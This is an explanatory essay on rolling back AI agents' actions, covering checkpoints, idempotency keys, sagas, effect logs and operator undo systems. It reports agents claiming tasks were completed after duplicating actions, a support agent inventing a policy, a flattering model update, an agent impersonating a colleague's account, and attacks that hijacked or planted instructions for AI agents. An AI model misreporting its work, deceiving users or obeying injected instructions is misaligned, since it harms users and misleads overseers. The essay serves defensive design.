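The 2.3% figure for unrecorded external effects is weak evidence about agents that handle money or messages. Most of the benchmark tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, so few runs contained an external action that could go unrecorded after a rollback.

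The high figures also don't measure how often harm occurs. Wu and colleagues used a broad test, counting a state as relevant if changing it could alter the outcome of the task. A replay that reached an equally good result in a different way might count as a failure, and a user who rolls back because she disliked the first result wants the second to differ. The differences between systems also depend on the setup. CrewAI's figure for a changed outside world, for example, was zero because it saved its checkpoints before the tasks had gathered any outside information.

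The detection seems reliable. When the researchers checked the cases by hand, 98.7% of the reported failures were real, and the software had missed almost none. They also picked 30 confirmed failures and showed that malicious instructions to the agent could exploit every one, so an attacker could cause these mismatches deliberately.

### Acting first or saving first

A framework can't reliably keep track of external actions just by choosing when to save, because the agent can crash between the action and the save. If the agent crashes after paying an invoice but before saving its progress, the restored agent has no record of the payment and pays again. If it saves "paid" first and crashes before paying, the restored agent never pays.

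Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed remote resources. Each time, they forced a failure between acting and saving, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting first led to duplicates in 90 workflows (93.8%) and saving first led to omissions in 93 (96.9%), so changing the order only replaced one error with the other. Because they forced a failure at that point every time, these figures don't measure how often the errors would happen in ordinary use.

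*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the output commit problem, which designers of fault-tolerant computers have studied for decades. A system that can roll back should send a message to the outside world only when it is certain never to return to a point before the message. The classic solution is to hold the message until the system has safely stored everything it needs to recover the state that produced it. This delays the message, but after a crash the system can always recover to that state or a later one.

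That answer doesn't work for a rewind menu, because the user can return to any checkpoint the product still keeps, even if it has safely stored later ones. No message is certain to survive while she can still go back, so the agent would have to hold its email until she accepted the turn.

### Keys that do not survive a restore

If an agent might repeat a request, the receiving service can make the repetition harmless. The sender attaches an idempotency key, and the service carries out only the first request with that key. The payment company Stripe, for example, returns the original result when the same key arrives again with the same details, and rejects the request if the details differ.

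Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how well agents use such keys, testing nine models on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. The experiments tested lost or delayed replies, not rollbacks, but the agent's uncertainty is similar because a request that times out may have failed or may still be on its way.

Checking before retrying doesn't always help, because a request that is still in transit doesn't show up yet. The most capable models duplicated the action in 56% of these cases. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the duplicate rate across the tested faults fell from 28% to 4%.

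The remaining duplicates mostly came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. In the tests with delayed requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries and caused no duplicates. They invented a new key in two retries, and both times the action happened twice. Agents nearly always reuse a key they can see in the conversation, but restoring the conversation to an earlier point can remove the key along with the request.

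Zheng and colleagues show how restoring a checkpoint can cause a duplicate payment. An agent transfers 500 dollars under a reference number it has just generated. A later step fails, the framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent generates a different number. The bank uses the number to recognise repeated requests, so it treats the second request as new and pays another 500 dollars. In tests with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank, all 10 restores led to a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did.

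Ten trials of one arrangement, with the checkpoint placed just before the transfer, can't show how common the failure is. An ordinary program that generated a random number after the checkpoint would fail in the same way, but a language model may also rewrite the request. Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in the hardware can make a model's output vary even with the settings that should make it most repeatable.

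This weakens another common safeguard, calculating the key from the contents of the request. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a key made from the original request may not match the regenerated one. If the first payment had the note "Invoice 114, March" and the second has "March payment for invoice 114", keys that include the note will differ.

A key that survives a restore has to come from something the restore doesn't change, such as the invoice number or the approval behind the payment. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and override any new key the model supplies on a retry. After a rollback, this works only if the harness keeps the key outside the recovery boundary. The service must also accept keys, and most actions that could be duplicated in Li's simulated services, which were designed to resemble real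 ones, had no such option.

A restore can also let an agent reuse a single-use approval. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again after a restore in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse, because the list was on the server, where the agent's rollback couldn't change it.

### Effect logs and durable execution

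An effect log does on the agent's side what that list does on the server. It records the agent's external actions, and a rollback leaves it unchanged. Zheng and colleagues propose a program called ACRFence that would keep such a log between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new external request with the logged ones:

- If the request means the same as an earlier one, the program returns the earlier response and doesn't repeat the action.
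- If the request differs in substance, for example because it names another recipient, the program blocks it, shows the agent the earlier entry and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch.
- If the request reuses a spent approval, the program tells the agent so before sending anything.

They had not built the program when they published the proposal, so nobody knows how accurate its comparisons would be, and mistakes could be expensive. The second model might mistake a wanted second payment for a repeat and return the old receipt, leaving the supplier unpaid. It might also mistake a repeat for a new payment and ask for a decision, which the agent or a hurried user might get wrong.

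The log is also incomplete if the connection fails after a request goes out, because it can show only that the agent tried. The program should then treat the outcome as unknown and ask the service or the user. Checking the outcome too early can mislead, as Li's timeout tests showed.

Durable execution instead saves the result of each completed step and, after a crash, reads the saved results rather than repeating the steps. This resembles the log-based recovery described in *A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* (2002), which combines checkpoints with a record of events that might turn out differently if repeated. For an agent, those events include the model's replies. Replaying a saved reply reproduces the original request, including its key and wording.

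That works after a crash, when the user wants the same run to continue. A user who rewinds usually wants a different run, so the system has to discard at least some of the saved replies, and the problem of new requests returns.

Frameworks also differ in how well they avoid repeating completed work. *Resume Means Resume* tested five of them without using a language model, so any repetition came from the framework. According to CrewAI's manual, it resumes "without re-running completed work", but the tested version repeated completed steps that had external effects. LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash, but not after pausing for a person's answer. LlamaIndex Workflows states that some steps may run again and that developers must make this safe.

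Pauses for approval could also fail when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, because each could carry out the approved action. A fix that recorded each used approval in a shared store let one process through and refused the rest. These results apply to particular releases, but a developer who relies on a framework to prevent double payments should test it by crashing a run on purpose.

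Zheng and colleagues surveyed twelve frameworks and found user reports and official warnings about repeated or leftover tool actions, including resent emails and repeated charges. Many of the reports don't involve a restore. Still, they found no framework that guaranteed a tool action would happen exactly once.

### Restoring both, and telling the agent

Restoring code and conversation to the same moment prevents the false test result in the patch example, and it requires no cooperation from outside services. Products that save both should make this the default. Restoring both also makes a stuck agent more likely to finish its task. Zhuang and colleagues had an agent retry 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure, starting from the failed state. It completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

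An agent can repeat a failure even when the conversation and the world are restored to the same point. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from written records. They concluded that returning the agents to just before the original error would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the tasks to check these judgements. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the sample was favourable to rollback.

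The developer therefore needs to tell the agent what happened. After restoring only the code, she could write: "I have undone your patch. The file is vulnerable again and the earlier test result no longer applies. The email to the security team has gone out, so don't send another." After restoring both the code and the conversation, she needs to mention only the email and what was wrong with the patch. One message is enough in either case, but she has to know about the email herself.

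A product could write the notice for her from its record of tool calls. It shouldn't rely on the agent's closing message, because Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of runs where they had duplicated an action. AgentRewind's notes show that information from an abandoned attempt helps the next one, but they mainly contained lessons, so they don't directly test such a notice.

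The notice should state what is unknown without offering so much assurance that the agent has no reason to ask for help. In one of Li's tests, the software told the agent that an action's outcome was unknown and that the software would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human for help in 3% of the runs with delayed requests, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The check couldn't detect requests that were still on their way.

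More precise records would also help. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in the agents' saved states whose meaning depended on the circumstances, most often the word "now". They recommend recording exact times, objects and versions instead. An entry such as "tests passed for version 4f2a of the file" would remain true after any restore, and the harness could compare that version with the file on disk before letting the agent submit it.

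## Actions that no rollback reaches

A notice can stop an agent from sending the same email twice, but it can't unsend the first one. Database designers faced this problem decades earlier, when their programs began to control machines and communicate with other companies' computers.

### Real actions

A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no trace. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted these actions by what must happen if the transaction fails partway. Nobody needs to undo an unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file. The system can and must undo a protected action, such as changing a database record, so it logs the old value first. A real action can't be undone. Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wing.

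He illustrates the difference with Theseus, who unwound a ball of string in the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let Theseus undo his journey, but not his killing of the Minotaur.

Gray's remedy is to defer real actions. While a transaction runs, the system only records that the cash machine should pay out 100 dollars. It carries out the recorded action only if the transaction succeeds, using a sequence number to discard duplicates after a crash.

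Deferral fails when the next step needs an answer from outside. Gray describes a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels with separate companies. Each company regards its booking as a finished transaction, so the travel agent can't undo it by restoring his own records. He has to run a compensating transaction, such as a cancellation. Gray proposed that each booking return the details of its compensating transaction, which the system would keep in a log the user could read. As a last resort, the compensation could be a message asking a human for help.

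### Sagas and a trip that ends with a festival

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned this idea into a general method. A saga is a long job divided into transactions T₁, …, Tₙ. Each takes effect immediately, so other programs can see its results before the whole job is done. The programmer supplies a compensation Cᵢ for each Tᵢ that the system may need to reverse. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

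- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if everything succeeds
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the job stops after step j

The compensations run in reverse order, so the system cancels a later step before removing anything that step relied on. They undo an action's own effect without necessarily restoring the old state. For example, if a flight has 40 reservations when the saga adds one, and other customers then add three, the compensation subtracts 1 from 44. Writing back the original 40 would also erase the other customers' bookings.

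Suppose an agent books a trip in four steps. It reserves a flight (T₁), a hotel (T₂) and a car (T₃), with cancellation fees of 50, 20 and 10 dollars. It then buys a 300-dollar festival ticket (T₄) that can't be refunded or resold.

| What happens | Sequence | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| No car is available | T₁ T₂ C₂ C₁ | 70 |
| The festival has sold out | T₁ T₂ T₃ C₃ C₂ C₁ | 80 |
| Every booking succeeds | T₁ T₂ T₃ T₄ | 0 |
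| The user rejects the finished trip | T₁ T₂ T₃ T₄ C₃ C₂ C₁ | 380 |

The missing C₄ does no harm in the first three cases, because no step that could fail comes after T₄. If the agent bought the ticket first, and each reservation had an independent 5% chance of failing, it would be left with a useless ticket on about 14% of trips. The loss would average about 43 dollars per trip. Buying the ticket last avoids this loss, but the festival may sell out in the meantime. Even if that happened on one trip in ten, the cancellation fees would average no more than 8 dollars per trip.

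The order of the bookings doesn't help a user who judges the trip only after it is booked. The agent can cancel the flight, hotel and car, but she still loses the price of the ticket. She needs to approve the ticket purchase, T₄, before it runs.

A trip with two non-refundable purchases carries a risk in any order, because the second purchase may fail after the first has been paid for. After the first purchase, it may be better to keep going than to cancel. In what Garcia-Molina and Salem call forward recovery, the system retries the remaining steps until they succeed. This needs no compensations, but it works only if every step will eventually succeed.

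A compensation can also fail, for example because it contains a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest providing an alternative version or having a programmer repair the faulty one. The saga locks no database records while it waits, so other work can continue, but the hotel's cancellation deadline may pass in the meantime.

### Why actions escape

Reversing an action gets harder once someone else has used the result. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain that if a second transaction has read data written by the first, undoing the first means undoing the second as well, and then perhaps others that relied on it. A system can prevent this inside one database by hiding unfinished work, but it can't hide an effect that has already happened in the outside world or undo what people did in response.

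Actions escape for different reasons, and one action can escape for several:

- Information disclosed: deleting the original doesn't delete the copies. In August 2025, attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The malicious code used AI coding agents on victims' machines to search for passwords and keys, and posted what it found in public GitHub repositories. GitHub took the repositories down, but the owners still had to replace their keys. A replaced key is useless to a thief, whereas nobody can replace a leaked medical history.
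- Messages read: a correction may arrive after the reader has acted. In April 2025, Cursor's AI support agent told customers about a rule limiting each subscription to one device. The rule didn't exist, but some customers had already announced that they were cancelling.
- Money moved with finality: on many cryptocurrency networks, no bank can reverse a transfer, so the sender depends on the recipient to return it. In March 2025, an attacker got into the controls of AIXBT, an automated cryptocurrency commentator, and made it send away about 55 ether, then worth roughly 100,000 dollars. Card payments are different, because banks can reverse some of them through chargebacks.
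- Software published and run by others: withdrawing a release stops new downloads but leaves installed copies in place. In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its Q coding extension in which an outsider had planted instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew it and said that a mistake in the planted code had prevented it from running.
- Changes to systems owned by others: the user may lack the access or the right to repair them. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's own state would not have restored the account name.
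- Physical acts: new software can change what a machine does next, but not what it has done. In October 2025, a driverless Waymo car ran over and killed a cat in San Francisco.
- Harm before reversal: even a perfect rollback takes effect only when someone performs it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The rollback couldn't change what people had decided in the meantime.

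The last class is easy to overlook because the rollback would pass a test. An agent that wrongly locks a patient's account can unlock it with one command, but the patient may have missed an appointment by then. The loss depends on how long the error lasted, which the recovery boundary doesn't measure.

### Buying time before an action becomes final

Designers can make many of these actions reversible for a while by separating the agent's request from its final effect. This extends Gray's deferral beyond a single transaction, and each method of separating them has a drawback.

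| Method | When the action becomes final | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | When someone sends it | A person has to read it while the recipient waits |
| Delayed sending | When the timer runs out | Correct messages arrive late too |
| Soft deletion | When the retention period ends | The data takes up storage and can still leak |
| Staged release | Separately for each group that receives it | Most users wait for fixes, and the first group tests them |
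| Held payment | When the payer or an intermediary releases it | The seller waits and may charge more |

Soft deletion marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period. This protects a user whose agent deletes the wrong customer record, but it can defeat the purpose of deleting private information. A deleted record can also survive in summaries made from it, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions. A product therefore needs a separate command for permanent deletion, which should require approval.

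A staged release gives new software to a small group before everyone else. If a program has a million users and 1% receive the new version first, a fault found at that stage has reached 10,000 people rather than a million. Staging does not protect those 10,000, and it works poorly for faults that take weeks to appear, unless the wider release waits that long.

The right length for a delay depends on how quickly someone would notice a mistake. Let d be the delay in minutes, g the cost of each minute, p the chance that the message is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong message goes out. Suppose errors take m minutes to notice on average and are equally likely to come to light in any minute. The share still unnoticed after d minutes is then e^(−d/m), and the expected cost is:

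Cost = gd + pL·e^(−d/m)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

d = m·ln(pL/gm)

If 2% of messages are wrong, each wrong message causes a loss of 500 if it is sent, an error takes 10 minutes on average to notice, and each minute of waiting adds a loss of 0.05, then the best delay before sending is 10 × ln 20, or about 30 minutes. This delay reduces the expected loss from 10 to about 2. If each minute of waiting adds a loss of 1 or more, as it might in a live conversation, the message should go out immediately.

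Gmail lets a sender cancel a message for up to 30 seconds. With the first set of figures, a window that short reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. The window suits a person who spots a typo just after sending, but an agent's user may be away when the message goes out. An agent's message should usually wait until the user has reviewed the turn, rather than for a fixed time.

The tool also needs to report that the action is pending. If it returns "sent" for a queued message, the agent may tell a colleague to look for a reply to an email that nobody has received. The status "queued until the user reviews it" would avoid this.

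### What 0.8% adds up to

Anthropic has estimated that 0.8% of the agent tool calls it sampled appear irreversible. That sounds rare, but agents make many calls. If each call were independent, the chance of at least one irreversible action in n calls would be:

1 − 0.992ⁿ

This gives about 15% for 20 calls, 55% for 100 and 98% for 500. A user who starts several long runs a day should therefore expect some of their effects to be permanent.

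The calls are not independent, however. An agent restructuring code may make hundreds of edits without affecting the outside world, while one answering customers may send an email every few minutes. Suppose that 90% of runs contain no irreversible calls, and in the other 10% each call has an 8% chance of being irreversible. The overall rate is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of runs with 100 calls would contain an irreversible call, rather than 55%, and those runs would average eight each.

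Errors also cluster. An agent with the wrong price list may send the same false quotation to every customer. These mistakes share one cause, so treating the emails as independent risks would make a run with fifty wrong messages look almost impossible.

The 0.8% also includes irreversible actions that the user wanted, so it is not an error rate. Most are probably of this kind, since an agent asked to answer a customer has to send the answer. The cost model depends on how often an irreversible action is wrong and how much damage it then does.

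The share of calls that are irreversible is a poor measure of the damage they could do. Suppose eight of an agent's 1,000 calls are irreversible. Seven are short messages that would each cost $1 if wrong, and one is a payment that would cost $50,000. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the messages add 14 cents to the expected loss and the payment adds $1,000. Replacing the payment with another such message would keep the share of irreversible calls at 0.8% but remove nearly all of the expected loss. A product that reports only this share could therefore look equally safe in both cases.

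### Agents that record their own compensations

Researchers have studied how agents store information much more than how to reverse its effects. In June 2026, Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found some rollback mechanism in 27, or 6%, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had been corrupted, or what resources it required.

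Even the count of 27 overstates the help available for irreversible actions, because it combines restoring an agent's internal information, compensating for a partly finished job and reversing an external effect such as a payment. According to Ding and colleagues, work on external effects is rarer still. The collection doesn't cover the whole field, and it centres on agents with lasting memory. But the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the count probably isn't low because they overlooked the topic.

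*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the saga method to agents. In one, SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensations when it builds the workflow, and the system runs them in reverse order if a step fails. Someone who checks the plan can then spot a missing compensation before the first step. But the model has to write each compensation before it knows exactly what the action will do, and an untested compensation may fail when the user needs it.

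STRATUS instead uses a separate undo agent, which keeps executed actions on a stack and reverses the latest first, as in a saga. The system measures how severe the problem is to decide whether to keep or reverse a group of changes. This approach depends on the measurement covering the harm that matters. If severity were based on failed page requests, for example, a repair that restored a website but exposed customer records would count as an improvement.

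Planarian records each compensation as the agent acts. When Guo and colleagues tested software administration tasks, full snapshots added 59% to completion time and Planarian added less than 3%. These figures show that a system can save state after every tool call with little delay, but they don't measure how completely its compensations repair a remote service.

A log of compensations is useful even when some entries are blank. In the festival example, before booking anything, the agent could show the user that three of the four steps can be cancelled for a listed fee and that the fourth, a purchase, has no remedy. She would then know which of them needed her attention.

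### Who labels an action irreversible

A system can defer an irreversible action or seek approval for it only if the action is first identified as irreversible. Tool developers often supply that label through hints they attach to each tool under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the shared standard for agents' tools. As Waghmare and Sufi note, the hints include whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive and whether it deals with an open world outside the program. Under the standard, these hints are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source, since a malicious developer could mark a dangerous tool as harmless.

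An accurate hint can mislead too. In the protocol, a destructive tool may delete or overwrite things, while a non-destructive one only adds to them. Sending an email or publishing a package only adds something, so a developer can correctly mark either as non-destructive. Deleting a file that has a good backup counts as destructive, although the user can easily restore it. A product that asks for approval only when the destructive hint is set would interrupt the user before deleting the file but not before sending the email.

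The read-only hint doesn't identify actions that disclose information. A web search sends its search terms to another company, so an agent that searches for a patient's name and diagnosis reveals both without changing any record. Zhai and colleagues argue that an action that doesn't change the world never needs a rollback. That holds for reading a local file, but not for a search that discloses private information.

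A label for a whole tool is also too coarse when the effect depends on the details of the call. A shell tool can list files or erase a disk, and a messaging tool can post a note to the user's own account or write to a journalist. If the developer chooses the more cautious label, the user has to approve many harmless calls and may stop reading the requests.

Reversibility also depends on settings and time. A deletion can be undone if the company has turned on soft deletion, but only until the retention period ends or an agent deletes the backups too. The tool's developer may not know the company's settings or whether the deleted data still exists. The company that installs the tool knows its own settings, but the user may be the only one who knows that a file is the last copy of her thesis.

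Before a call runs, *POLAR* searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, and blocks the call if its reversibility score is too low. This follows a definition from research on automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some later sequence restores the initial state. Whether an action counts as reversible therefore depends on what the description of that state includes. Deleting a sent email restores the initial state if the description covers only the sender's mailbox, but no sequence of actions can restore it if the description includes what the recipient knows. The tested version of POLAR checked proposed calls against the information available about the current state, without simulating everything that would be true afterwards.

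A more useful label would list who can reverse the action, until when, at what cost, and which effects would remain. For the hotel, it might read "the user can cancel until Friday for 20 dollars". For the festival ticket, it would read "no refund or resale", and the agent should ask before buying. If a tool doesn't provide this information, the agent should treat a call that leaves the recovery boundary as irreversible until someone who knows the service says otherwise.

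## System-level undo for human operators

When an agent makes a mistake on a live service, customers keep using the service until someone notices, so restoring a backup removes their work along with the mistake. Operators, the staff who run servers, have always had the same problem. In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an undo system for operators that returned the service to its state before the mistake and then restored what customers had done since.

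### Recovery-oriented computing

The undo system came out of a joint research project by Berkeley and Stanford. Patterson and colleagues described the project's approach in *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002). They treated hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved", and focused on repairing failures quickly instead of making them rarer. Their data showed that operator error was the leading cause of outages at Internet sites.

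The case for fast repair starts from availability, the fraction of time a system is up and able to do its job. Fox, in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, gives the formula:

Availability = MTTF/(MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF, the mean time to failure, is how long the system runs on average before it fails. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is how long it then takes on average to get the system working again, including any time before someone notices the failure. Suppose a system fails after 1,000 hours on average and takes 10 hours to repair. Its owner could make repairs ten times faster or failures ten times rarer:

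| | MTTF | MTTR | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.0% | 87 hours |
| Faster repair | 1,000 hours | 1 hour | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Rarer failures | 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |

Availability depends only on the ratio of time to failure to repair time, so dividing repair time by some factor helps as much as multiplying time to failure by the same factor. Faster repair is also easier to verify. Stanford University's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* (2003) points out that engineers can measure repair time directly, whereas the time to failure can be as long as 120 years.

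Two systems with equal availability can cause different amounts of harm. The system with faster repair still fails almost nine times a year, while the one with rarer failures fails less than once. If each failure sends a wrong email to every customer, repairing the server in one hour instead of ten doesn't reduce the number of emails. The argument for fast repair therefore applies to agents only where the harm depends on how long a system stays in a bad state.

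### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, added undo to an existing email server. One of the mistakes they had in mind was a badly configured spam filter. Suppose an operator installs one at 9:00, and the server throws away genuine messages until she notices at 15:00. Correcting the filter protects only later mail. Restoring the server's 9:00 state doesn't recover the lost messages either, because they arrived afterwards, and it also removes the mail that did get through. Brown and Patterson's system has three steps:

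1. Rewind: the system returns everything stored on the server, including the operating system, to its state just before 9:00.
2. Repair: the operator corrects the filter. She can change anything else too, and can even replace the mail software if the new version accepts the same kinds of requests.
3. Replay: the system sends the six hours of user requests to the repaired server. Each incoming message now goes through the corrected filter, and the users' own changes to their mailboxes happen again.

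Replay depends on a proxy, a program that sits between the users and the server and records each request before the server handles it. The record therefore includes messages that the faulty filter later discarded. Brown and Patterson contrast this with a commercial recovery product that used logs from inside the mail server. If the server was misconfigured, those logs would almost certainly lack the mail it had wrongly rejected.

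The proxy turns each request into what Brown and Patterson call a verb, a description of what the user wanted done, such as "delete this message". It doesn't record the resulting changes to the server's files, because replaying them would overwrite the repaired server with data that the faulty one had produced.

A recorded request also has to keep its meaning on the repaired server. Mail programs can refer to a message by its position in a folder. If a user deleted message 12 and the replay brings back two earlier messages, number 12 refers to a different message. The system therefore gives every message a permanent identifier and uses it to record the deletion. It also converts relative times into absolute ones, much as Wu and colleagues now recommend for agents' saved states.

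Requests from different users can arrive at the same moment, and the server may not handle them in the order the proxy received them. The proxy checks whether the order of two requests matters and, if it does, holds back the later one until the earlier one finishes. This gives it a reliable order for the replay. Some forms of selective undo for documents also test whether order matters.

The storage device could hold only 31 snapshots, so the system kept up to 20 from the past day and spread the rest over as much as a month. To reach an exact time, it restored the nearest earlier snapshot and replayed requests up to that point. It also took a snapshot before rewinding, so the operator could cancel the whole operation.

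The repair step makes the replay worthwhile. Some bugs occur every time the program receives a certain input, and the University of Washington's lecture notes, *undo & selective replay*, explain that restoring and replaying can't fix these unless something changes in between. Rewinding can also bring back faults that the operator had already fixed. *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, warns that rolling back an unstable release may reintroduce security vulnerabilities. If rewinding removes a security update, the operator needs to install it again before the replay.

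### Users who have already seen the old version

A replay can change things that users have already seen. For example, a corrected spam filter might remove a message that someone read that morning. Ordinary log-based recovery avoids such contradictions by never rolling back past anything that has reached the outside world. Brown and Patterson allow such rollbacks and handle the contradictions that result.

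They reason that most differences after a replay are improvements, such as the return of lost mail, so the system looks for problems only in what a user has already seen. The first time it shows a user something, it stores a fingerprint of the output, and during the replay it compares the new output with that. Its response depends on the difference:

| Difference after the replay | Response |
|---|---|
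| New messages appear, or the order changes | Ignore it |
| A message the user had seen is missing or altered | Send the user an apology that explains what changed and why |
| A folder needed for saving a message is missing | Create a substitute in a "Lost&Found" folder and use it for later requests too |
| A delivery that failed the first time now succeeds | Deliver the message, unless the sender has already received the final failure notice |

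The last row works because the system delays the final notice, typically by four hours. The sender immediately gets a provisional notice that delivery has failed and that the server will keep trying. If the operator fixes the fault before the final notice goes out, the message still arrives. After that, the system won't deliver the message during a replay, because the sender may have already responded to the notice, for example by sending the information another way.

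The same reasoning applies to errors that users see immediately. If someone tries to create a folder with an illegal name, sees the error and chooses another name, the replay doesn't retry the first request, even if the repaired server would now accept it.

Users' decisions are harder to handle. A user may have deleted a message because of what it said, and the replay may then change the text. The system can't determine why she deleted it, so it assumes that later conflicting requests might depend on what she saw. It typically cancels only requests that would destroy or overwrite something, and notifies her so that she can decide again. She may have some tidying up to do, but she doesn't lose data she might want.

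Brown and Patterson believed that users would accept changes to their mailboxes if the system explained them, because people already accepted notices from virus filters in place of suspicious messages. That is plausible for a missing newsletter, but an explanation doesn't recover the money if a user paid a fraudulent invoice before the corrected filter removed it.

Brown and Patterson's choice of service also kept such problems small. Their server received and stored mail for its own users, and the undo system didn't try to reverse anything those users sent. They called unsending email on the Internet the most challenging end-user problem and said they didn't intend to tackle it.

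### What the email system cost to run

Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic equivalent to the daily peak of an Internet provider with 10,000 users.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay per session | From 62 milliseconds for an empty delivery session to 484 for a typical mail-reading session |
| Storage for recorded requests | About 0.45 GB per 1,000 users per day |
| Rewinding | 9 minutes 50 seconds |
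| Replaying | 8.8 requests per second |

The delay was small enough that users would hardly notice it. At the measured rate, a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests for all 10,000 users. That estimate leaves out the effect of a software bug that more than doubled the size of the log in the test.

Most of the rewinding time was spent copying files so that the operator could still cancel the rewind. The storage device's built-in restore took only 8 seconds, but it destroyed all later snapshots.

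The system's main weakness was slow replay. It replayed requests only about 1.3 times as fast as they had originally arrived at peak, which was 6.7 per second. In the spam-filter example, six hours of peak traffic would take about 4.6 hours to replay. During that time, users could read their mail but not change their mailboxes, and new messages would wait in a queue. Whether this counts as downtime depends on what the users need. Brown and Patterson traced the slowness mainly to opening a new connection for every request, which better software could avoid. Even then, replay would take longer the later the operator noticed her mistake.

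The 2003 tests involved no human operators. In *Experience with Evaluating Human-Assisted Recovery Processes*, Brown, Chung and Kakes later evaluated the email undo tool with human participants. They found that the tool made the service more dependable, but that parts of its behaviour needed improvement. Brown and Patterson had also wanted to know how undo would change operators' behaviour, a question that is just as important for people who supervise agents.

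### Agent rollback usually stops after the rewind

Brown and Patterson's system discards the operator's mistake and keeps the users' requests. Agent products rarely separate the two, so the shop that restored its database would also lose 300 customers' orders.

Suppose an agent had introduced a pricing error there, and the shop had recorded its customers' requests through a proxy. The developer could restore the database, correct the price calculation and replay the 300 orders. The replay would have to reuse the recorded payment results to avoid charging anyone twice.

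The shop's undo system would also need a rule for prices that customers had already seen. If the error had reduced a price from 50 to 40 dollars, the replay would create 50-dollar orders for customers who had agreed to pay 40. The shop could honour the lower price or ask for another 10 dollars. A developer can program either response, but someone at the shop has to choose one.

Some agent systems replay recorded work to preserve what a program has already done, whereas a user who rejects an agent's work wants to keep only what other people did. ToolPro, described in *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026), reuses saved results much as durable execution does, so a repaired program can run again without repeating its completed changes.

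Replay would be difficult to add to an ordinary coding agent because a proxy works best when all requests pass through one well-defined interface, as they do with email. In a project folder, text editors, formatters and package installers all write files directly, and a saved file doesn't record what its author was trying to do. Separate Git branches are a simpler way to protect a colleague's work.

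Live web services are a more promising use. For a website with customers, Brown and Patterson suggest placing the proxy between the part that displays the pages and the application behind it. The proxy could record orders and account changes while an agent maintains the application. A company that gives an agent control over live data has more reason to build such a proxy than a developer working alone on a folder of code.

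### STRATUS: undo for agents that operate cloud services

Fox notes that the US telephone system achieved 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, and argues that no system can reach this level if humans must take part in every operational decision. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has agents make those decisions, and cites Brown and Patterson's work as the source of its system-wide undo operation.

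STRATUS repairs services that run on Kubernetes, a platform that manages programs across many machines. It uses four agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, and neither may change anything. A third tries to repair the service, and the fourth undoes repairs that make things worse. "Worse" has an exact definition, a severity score:

Severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. Each repair then goes through four steps:

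1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change the system.
3. It measures the severity again.
4. It keeps the changes if the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

If undo works perfectly, the severity after any number of repairs can't exceed its initial value. A repair that the agent keeps doesn't raise the severity, and undoing a rejected repair returns it to its previous level. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression. It doesn't ensure progress, because the agent may also keep repairs that leave the severity the same.

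In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the agent keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. The intermediate values, which Chen and colleagues describe as hidden, are hidden only from the other agents. Customers would have to use a service at severity 30 until the undo finished.

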